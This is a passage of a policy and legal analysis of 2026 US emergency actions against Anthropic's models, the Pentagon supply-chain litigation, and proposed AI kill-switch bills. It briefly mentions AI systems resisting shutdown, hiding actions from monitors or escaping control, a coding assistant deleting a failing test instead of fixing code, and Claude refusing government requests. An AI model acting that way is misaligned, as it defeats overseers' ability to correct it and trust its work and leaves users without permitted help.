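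Regulatory capture by Amazon seems unlikely. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. It also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Anthropic's models. Amazon develops its own models too, but a company would not normally try to hurt a rival in which it owned such a large stake. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every leading lab's models, and nobody has reported that he asked for a ban. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not share the details.

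Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials before the order. It did not name them, so the public cannot tell whether any was a direct competitor.

Amazon does fairly well by the standards that separate a sound warning from a self-serving one, because it told Anthropic about the flaw and later helped review the evidence. The government does worse, because it acted before anyone without a stake had publicly checked the claim and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond.

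### What eighteen days cost

Commerce took two products off the world market in about a day, far faster than the FDA or the CFPB had acted. That speed would have mattered a lot if Amazon had found a way to unlock everything Mythos could do, because an attacker needs only a few hours.

Getting the requirement lifted took much longer, largely because nobody had said what Anthropic needed to do. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which most experts consider impossible with current methods. The four House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide. Senior technical staff flew to Washington, and by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. The eventual settlement required the company to cooperate but set no public standard that another developer could try to meet.

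Much of the order's harm fell outside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the leading government testers of frontier models, lost access to the two models while it was still evaluating them. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were trying out. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". European governments were already moving away from American suppliers before the order, but it gave supporters of that shift a strong example.

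About 80 security professionals signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under President George W. Bush, blamed "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

These losses are easy to exaggerate. Fable had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. No one appears to have published a serious estimate of the total. The greater harm may be to later products, because customers now know that an American model can become unavailable on a Friday evening. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw a continuing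 danger that the government could turn its models off again.

Commerce had milder options. It could have given Anthropic a week to improve the classifier while monitoring for attacks, or exempted the company's own staff and allied governments from the start. It could also have added an end date to the letter with almost no delay, so that the order would lapse unless officials renewed it and gave reasons.

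### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic never sued over the order. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its exclusion as a supply-chain risk, and it wanted its models back quickly. A lawsuit might have taken months and would have hurt the talks. The company publicly thanked the administration for working with it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose, California, sued instead. It makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export control statute and the emergency powers statute,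 according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also relied on the exemption for informational materials.

Legion would have had trouble proving its harm. It described Fable as integral to building and running its platform, but Anthropic had released Fable only three days before the order. Legion's argument that Commerce had no power to act at all was stronger. Export law limits the usual routes to judicial review, so challengers do best with this kind of argument.

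No judge ruled on that argument. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". By dropping the case, Legion gave up the chance to seek a ruling after access was restored. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if such orders are usually too short-lived for a court to rule on in time and the same plaintiff is likely to face another.

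Commerce therefore ended June with its claim to the power intact. It had used the power once, obtained commitments in return for stopping, and kept the right to use it again. Daniel Bernstein's suit over encryption had ended in much the same way, though it took eight years.

### Other companies adjust

On June 26, the day Commerce partly exempted Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had planned a general launch but agreed to the government's request to begin with a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the process was not quite optimal. OpenAI is not known to have received an order. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

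OpenAI may have had its own worries about GPT-5.6, and it had shown the model to the government before the announcement. But it had also just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. In July, when a congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This was an agency threat in Wu's sense, and it was effective because listeners knew the agency had carried it out a month earlier.

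Anthropic went beyond Commerce's three conditions. It offered the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and significant computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common way to score a bypass by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, and how easily an attacker could find and use it. Such a scale would have been useful on June 12. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the amount of ability it unlocked. Anthropic also asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, as its chief executive had done in an essay before the order.

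The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, came to Washington on August 4 to review the framework. The thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to The Next Web.

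Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Excluding open models is strange from a safety perspective, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open one. The exclusion makes more sense given Commerce's limited leverage, since export controls give it little to threaten an open developer with.

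Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them and an enemy could learn what worries the NSA. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. People in the industry told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026) that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The three labs that commented on the draft also gained an advantage over smaller competitors that could not read the final version. Nobody has shown that these labs shaped the terms in their own favour, but an outsider would have no way to find out.

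Critics from both left and right have said the arrangement amounts to licensing. The Center for American Progress wrote that the framework was voluntary "in name only", while accepting that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It imagined a president secretly giving one political party's committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The R Street Institute argued that the June 12 order was the preclearance system the president had disclaimed, that it involved less process than the voluntary framework, and that any later administration could use it against any lab.

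The charge that this is a licensing system is accurate for a few companies. Licensing needs a rule requiring developers to get permission and a penalty for those who don't. No published rule requires Anthropic or OpenAI to ask before releasing a closed frontier model, but Anthropic lost its models after the government changed its mind about a release, and OpenAI waited for approval. A start-up with a modest model, or a developer of open models, can probably release without permission.

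An ordinary licensing law would also give applicants a written standard, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and someone to appeal to. Bills now before Congress would supply some of these. Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reported that companies still did not know who would examine their models or exactly how to begin the process. One source summarized the official definition by saying that developers know when they are making a new frontier model.

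## The Pentagon's 2026 exclusion of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

When the export order arrived in June, Anthropic was already suing the government over its use of two other dormant powers. In March 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws that the government had never publicly used against an American company. Each law has its own route to court, so Anthropic brought two cases. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington, although both cases involved the same officials and mostly the same facts.

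The dispute was over Anthropic's bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Both had been in its terms for military use since the Pentagon began using the model in 2024. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow "all lawful uses" or face either exclusion or the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on February 26.

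### Two laws about sabotage

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared that a global computer industry left military systems open to attack. The newer law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers other agencies as well as the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains how section 4713 works.

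| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What an official may do | Exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Bar an agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct creates a risk | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting it | Much the same, plus extracting data or "otherwise" manipulating a product |
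| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the kinds of exclusion the agency may use |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the milder measures considered | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, DC (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |

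According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials announced the exclusion before they had done the paperwork. On the afternoon of Friday, February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He called the decision final and said that no business that dealt with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

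On Monday, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, finished a four-page memo justifying the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Anthropic received two letters, one under each law, and an email from Michael saying he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive one of the determinations until March 19, ten days after it had sued.

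### San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On August 27, after the government had produced its full record, she ruled all three unlawful. She called the record "slim" because Michael's memo was the only analysis in it.

The memo's main warning was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not dispute, that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change anything, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before deciding whether to install it. The government then stopped relying on the warning and argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. It also conceded that Claude was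 no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left its distrust of Anthropic as its remaining argument.

Lin held that distrust was not enough to exclude a supplier under section 3252. She read "adversary" and "sabotage" as referring to covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's own 2012 instruction, written soon after Congress passed the law, had attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin relied on the law's wording and purpose, and did not count its lack of use against American companies as evidence in itself. She warned that the government's "breathtakingly broad" reading would let a secretary exclude any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult.

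She also found that officials had skipped steps. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth told six congressional committees by letter that no milder measure was available, but he did not discuss any. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The government replied that ordinary procurement rules would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this concern in his memo, and that those rules appear to cover subcontractors too.

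Officials might make such mistakes with any power they have rarely used, but Lin attributed these to retaliation against Anthropic for its public criticism, which she found violated the First Amendment. Under the usual test, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

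Much of the evidence came from officials themselves. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. Lin found this unpersuasive because the two restrictions had been in place for years. During that time the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The government had also kept working with the company after the designation, including on its Mythos model, which would be odd if it suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

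An unused power is well suited to retaliation because a victim has little to compare its treatment with. If an agency often excludes suppliers, a company can point to others that behaved the same way and kept their contracts. Anthropic had no such cases to cite, so it relied heavily on officials' statements about it to show retaliation. A more discreet secretary could have signed the same determination and left a judge with far less evidence of his motive.

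Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation. She cited *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier about a company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Under that ruling, the government must normally hear from a company before calling it a national security risk, unless it shows a particular need for urgency, and Lin saw none here. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown enough to prove it.

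Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. It can choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

### Washington

Anthropic did much worse under section 4713. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. The judges had found no precedent that shed much light on the questions, so they weighed the harms without addressing the merits, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The law's novelty therefore helped the government at this stage, because Anthropic had no earlier rulings to show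 that it would probably win. The company remained under the exclusion for more than five months, until the court decided the case.

On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected Anthropic's argument that section 4713 covers only suppliers with bad motives, focusing on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". They took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic.

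Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" when the court heard the case in May. In her dissent, she argued that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk, and even as a certainty.

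The wording gives the majority some support, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the acts it listed. But the majority's reading covers a great deal of ordinary business. If a software company sells the Pentagon a licence for 500 users and its program locks out the 501st, the company is controlling a product in a way that denies its use, so it would seem to meet the definition. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were unavailable, but the majority thought judges owe it more deference on these national security judgments. Henderson's reading seems better, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

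The two courts also drew different conclusions from largely the same evidence. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that the company took no action, and that its chief executive had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection. In Katsas's view, the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

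His concern was more reasonable than Michael's warning about a remote shutdown. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, so a model might refuse an order without anyone at the company intervening. But the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks planned for it, which should reveal many such refusals in advance. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description fits every frontier model, and other developers' models can be unpredictable too. The government's lawyer put more weight on trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

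### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different laws, so a judge can consistently hold that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under section 3252 but is a "person" whose restrictions create a risk under section 4713. The difference in wording also affects how much deference helps the government. Lin was willing to defer on national security, but she read section 3252 as requiring some reason to suspect covert sabotage, and the Pentagon had none. The majority read section 4713 to mean that the restrictions Anthropic openly admitted were enough to create a risk, so the judges could defer to the Pentagon on how serious that risk was.

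The courts were also judging different actions. Lin reviewed the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure that kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can refuse to use Claude and keep contractors from using Anthropic's products for Pentagon work, but it cannot punish a contractor for buying Claude for its own accounts department. Civilian agencies can keep using Claude.

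The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted because of Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it acted because the company refused an essential contract term. Both courts were explaining decisions that Hegseth made on the same day, and at most one can be right about the main reason. Lin had more evidence, since the post and the wider bans went far beyond anything a contract dispute would require. The D.C. Circuit could treat the narrower exclusion as something the Pentagon might have done regardless of Anthropic's speech.

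The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could act before hearing from Anthropic because it notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. Section 4713 allows this when the need is urgent. Yet the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic pointed out that it was expected to keep supplying the model in the meantime. An agency may need to start a slow transition immediately, but the Pentagon could probably have waited a week to hear from the company.

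The two cases suggest that broad wording and an exception for emergencies help an agency considerably when it defends a rarely used power in court. The size of the effect is unclear, though, because the cases also had different judges. Trump had appointed both judges in the Washington majority, according to Bloomberg Government, and a different panel might have agreed with Henderson.

### Contractors

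Hegseth's post frightened many companies that had no part in the dispute. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, which described their "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the FDA. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government answered that the company had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked most of the measures.

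Four technology trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance". They feared the government could treat any of them the same way. Employees of other AI companies also warned that experts would become less willing to discuss AI's dangers openly.

In March, government lawyers tried to reassure contractors by interpreting the measures narrowly. They said a defence contractor could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. Contractors had to decide whether to believe Hegseth or the lawyers, knowing that the Pentagon could punish them by quietly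 giving the next contract to someone else.

The September ruling revived these worries. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go well beyond what the court upheld, but it is a sensible precaution for a company that depends on Pentagon contracts and can easily buy a rival's model. Outsiders can observe this chilling effect because the companies were already customers.

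CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) came out on the day of the decision. A week later, the group argued that the court had turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers over contract terms. Concern about the exclusion was unusually broad, extending beyond trade associations, which often object to government power over their members. Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including retired military officers, former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. A fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

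### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's. Anthropic warned that American companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

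The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the split decision and the disagreement with Lin also make a rehearing more likely.

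No other appeals court can review an exclusion under section 4713, so the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk will apply to every federal supplier of information technology unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

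## Writing a reserve power over AI into law

Congress could create a reserve power over AI that would stay unused until a stated condition arose, instead of leaving officials to adapt old laws. Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills with such powers on July 23, 2026, and senators were soon negotiating a third proposal. Whether any of the three would work better than the old laws depends on details such as who can issue an order and how soon a judge can review it.

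### The proposals in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill proposed by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to use that ability after a serious incident. Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

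The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill led by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), is much broader. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, and the largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. The commerce secretary could restrict a model in an emergency.

Under the Senate proposal, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge by the company in federal court (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). *Senate AI bill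 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that senators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

None of the three has come close to passing. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold in late September that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The committee's top Democrat then presented her own framework, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since July 23, when the House sent the bill to two committees. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists that bill as in committee too. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. They may find more support, since Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center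 Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes growing interest in both parties.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Senate draft, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Secretary of homeland security, through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency | Commerce secretary | Not settled |
| Condition | A "covered incident" has happened, such as a loss of control | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Officials judge a model unsafe |
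| Evidence | A determination, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A preliminary determination for a first order, and a written finding for a longer one | Tests, but by whom is in dispute |
| Length of an order | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Not reported |
| Notice and reasons | No advance notice, and a report to Congress | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time; the order gives reasons and the conditions for lifting it | Not reported |
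| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition filed within 60 days | Federal trial court in Washington, but only after the 90-day order | Federal court |
| Expiry of the power itself | None | None | Not reported |
| Who must raise the alarm | The company, within 15 days of learning of an incident | A licensed verifier, within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk | Not reported |

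### Who holds the power

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic illustrates the risk when an official holds power over a company while publicly quarrelling with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still argued in a June essay, quoted by Rozenshtein, that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if a third party's assessment shows unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June export order against Anthropic came a few days later and included no such protection.

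The House bills would not provide much either, because each gives the final decision to a member of the president's cabinet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would choose that adviser and could ignore the advice. The AI Kill Switch Act involves three departments or agencies, so a secretary with a grudge would have to involve more people, but they would all work for the same president.

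In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The sponsors of the House bills try to answer the last two questions. Deciding who should hold the power is harder, because an official independent enough to resist a vindictive president may also be slow to act in an emergency, or hard to remove after a bad decision.

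*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a separate review agency whose leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms. The agency would be built from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing office. Critics consider that office too exposed to politics to be a regulator, and Rasser agrees that this is true of it today. Fixed terms would help only if courts let Congress limit the president's power to fire the agency's leaders, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's ability to set such limits.

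### The condition and the evidence

Old conditions can become hard to apply, as the balance-of-payments test in the 1974 trade law did after exchange rates changed. Both House bills reduce this risk by measuring harm in deaths and dollars, measures that should still make sense in 2040.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also covers a system that interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or escapes control. DHS would have to determine that such an incident "has occurred", so it could not use the Act against a model because criminals might misuse it in the future, which was the government's stated worry about Anthropic's Fable 5.

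The condition is also too broad. The bill defines a loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program would arguably qualify. DHS's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over a deleted test, but a hostile secretary would almost always have an incident to cite.

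The FRONTIER Act covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone build a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An emergency order would require a present or impending risk.

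This definition might not have settled the June dispute. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable. One clause of the bill counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", which would favour Anthropic. But another clause exempts information only if people can also get it from a source other than an AI model. A court could rule either way on help available only from rival chatbots.

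Drafters also have to decide which models the power covers. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, because a fixed one can fail quickly. Their example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

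The AI Kill Switch Act starts with the same $100 million figure but requires DHS to update its definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the under secretary could only raise that threshold. That limit prevents an agency from extending its power to small developers, but if someone trained a dangerous model with a tenth of that computation, the commerce secretary could not use the emergency power against it until Congress changed the law. A better rule might let the agency lower the threshold temporarily, with a deadline for Congress to approve the change.

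The longer an order lasts, the more evidence it should require. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting down a model costs its developer and customers $20 million a day, and that the incident officials fear would cost $5 billion. A three-day order costs $60 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.2% chance of preventing the incident. For a 45-day order, the threshold is 18%, and for a 90-day order it is 36%. Officials can therefore reasonably act on weak evidence for a few days, but not for months.

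The FRONTIER Act partly follows this reasoning, because the secretary would need a full written finding only for the longer order. But 45 days is a long time to rely on a preliminary view. The arithmetic also gives officials a reason to exaggerate the feared harm, because if it were $500 billion instead of $5 billion, a 0.36% chance would justify the 90-day order. The bill requires a technical assessment before the full finding, but a secretary who had not yet published methods for making one could skip it.

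### How long an order lasts, and what it must explain

Commerce set no end date for the June order, and the FCC kept its temporary limits on San Diego cable operators for years. A short time limit puts the burden on the government, because an order ends unless an official takes responsibility for continuing it.

The FRONTIER Act sets good limits on orders. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue a second one on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. A company could apply to have an order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

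Two gaps remain. The bill requires advance notice in most cases but sets no minimum period, so the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly got in June might still count. And the secretary would not have to publish provisional orders, only final ones. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days, but a customer might never see the reasons for a shutdown that interrupted its business for six weeks.

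The AI Kill Switch Act is much weaker on these points. An order would have no end date, and the bill does not require DHS to give the company its reasons. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would be treated as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. The bill does require the company to tell its users about the order and how it might affect them. DHS would also have to consider milder measures in its rules, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

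### Courts and other laws

Agencies have often avoided a court ruling on a doubtful power by withdrawing an order before judges could decide the case. The FRONTIER Act could make this easier. Under the bill, no court could review or suspend a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, it seems no court could ever review it. The June order lasted 18 days, so under the bill it would have ended before any judge could consider the ordinary legal objections to it.

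The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. A company that accepted the law but accused the secretary of punishing it for its speech might not qualify. It could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but the secretary or an appointee of the secretary would decide the outcome.

The drafters had a good reason to keep judges out at first, because a judge who wrongly suspends an order could allow a disaster that no later ruling can undo. That risk justifies a delay of several days, but not 45. Congress could let a court review a provisional order after one week and suspend it only if the government had no reasonable basis for it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go straight to the appeals court but would set no deadline for a ruling.

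The FRONTIER Act deals better with another problem. Officials who lose one power can use another, as President Trump did with his tariffs. The bill would make its emergency power the only one that any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason.

Officials could still give another reason, as they did against Anthropic when they cited foreign military intelligence and distrust of a supplier. Neither is clearly a claim about imminent catastrophe. The bill covers action based "in whole or in substantial part" on such a claim, so a judge could question the official explanation, but the company would have to prove the officials' actual reasons.

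### Complaints from rivals

Neither House bill would stop a company from privately asking a cabinet secretary to restrict a competitor, but the FRONTIER Act would give the secretary another source of warnings. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

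These verifiers would have conflicting incentives. Each very large developer would choose and hire its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to avoid annoying it. But the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models that verifier had approved proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report even weak evidence of a problem. The bill would require conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports by government auditors on the verifiers' independence, which could help show which incentive was stronger.

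Rasser calls the June order "the very definition of capture", because officials acted on a company's private claim without independent checks. That charge is too strong, given Amazon's large stake in Anthropic, but his remedies are still useful: several competing evaluators, limits on officials moving to companies they have regulated, funding from Congress instead of industry fees, and public findings. The bills would be stronger if they also required the secretary to record who complained about a model and what stake they had in the outcome.

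Large developers may also influence the law. When Amodei promised to push for strong AI legislation, Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them, according to Newsweek. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't obviously protect the leading companies from smaller rivals, because its verification duty would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

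### When the power itself should expire

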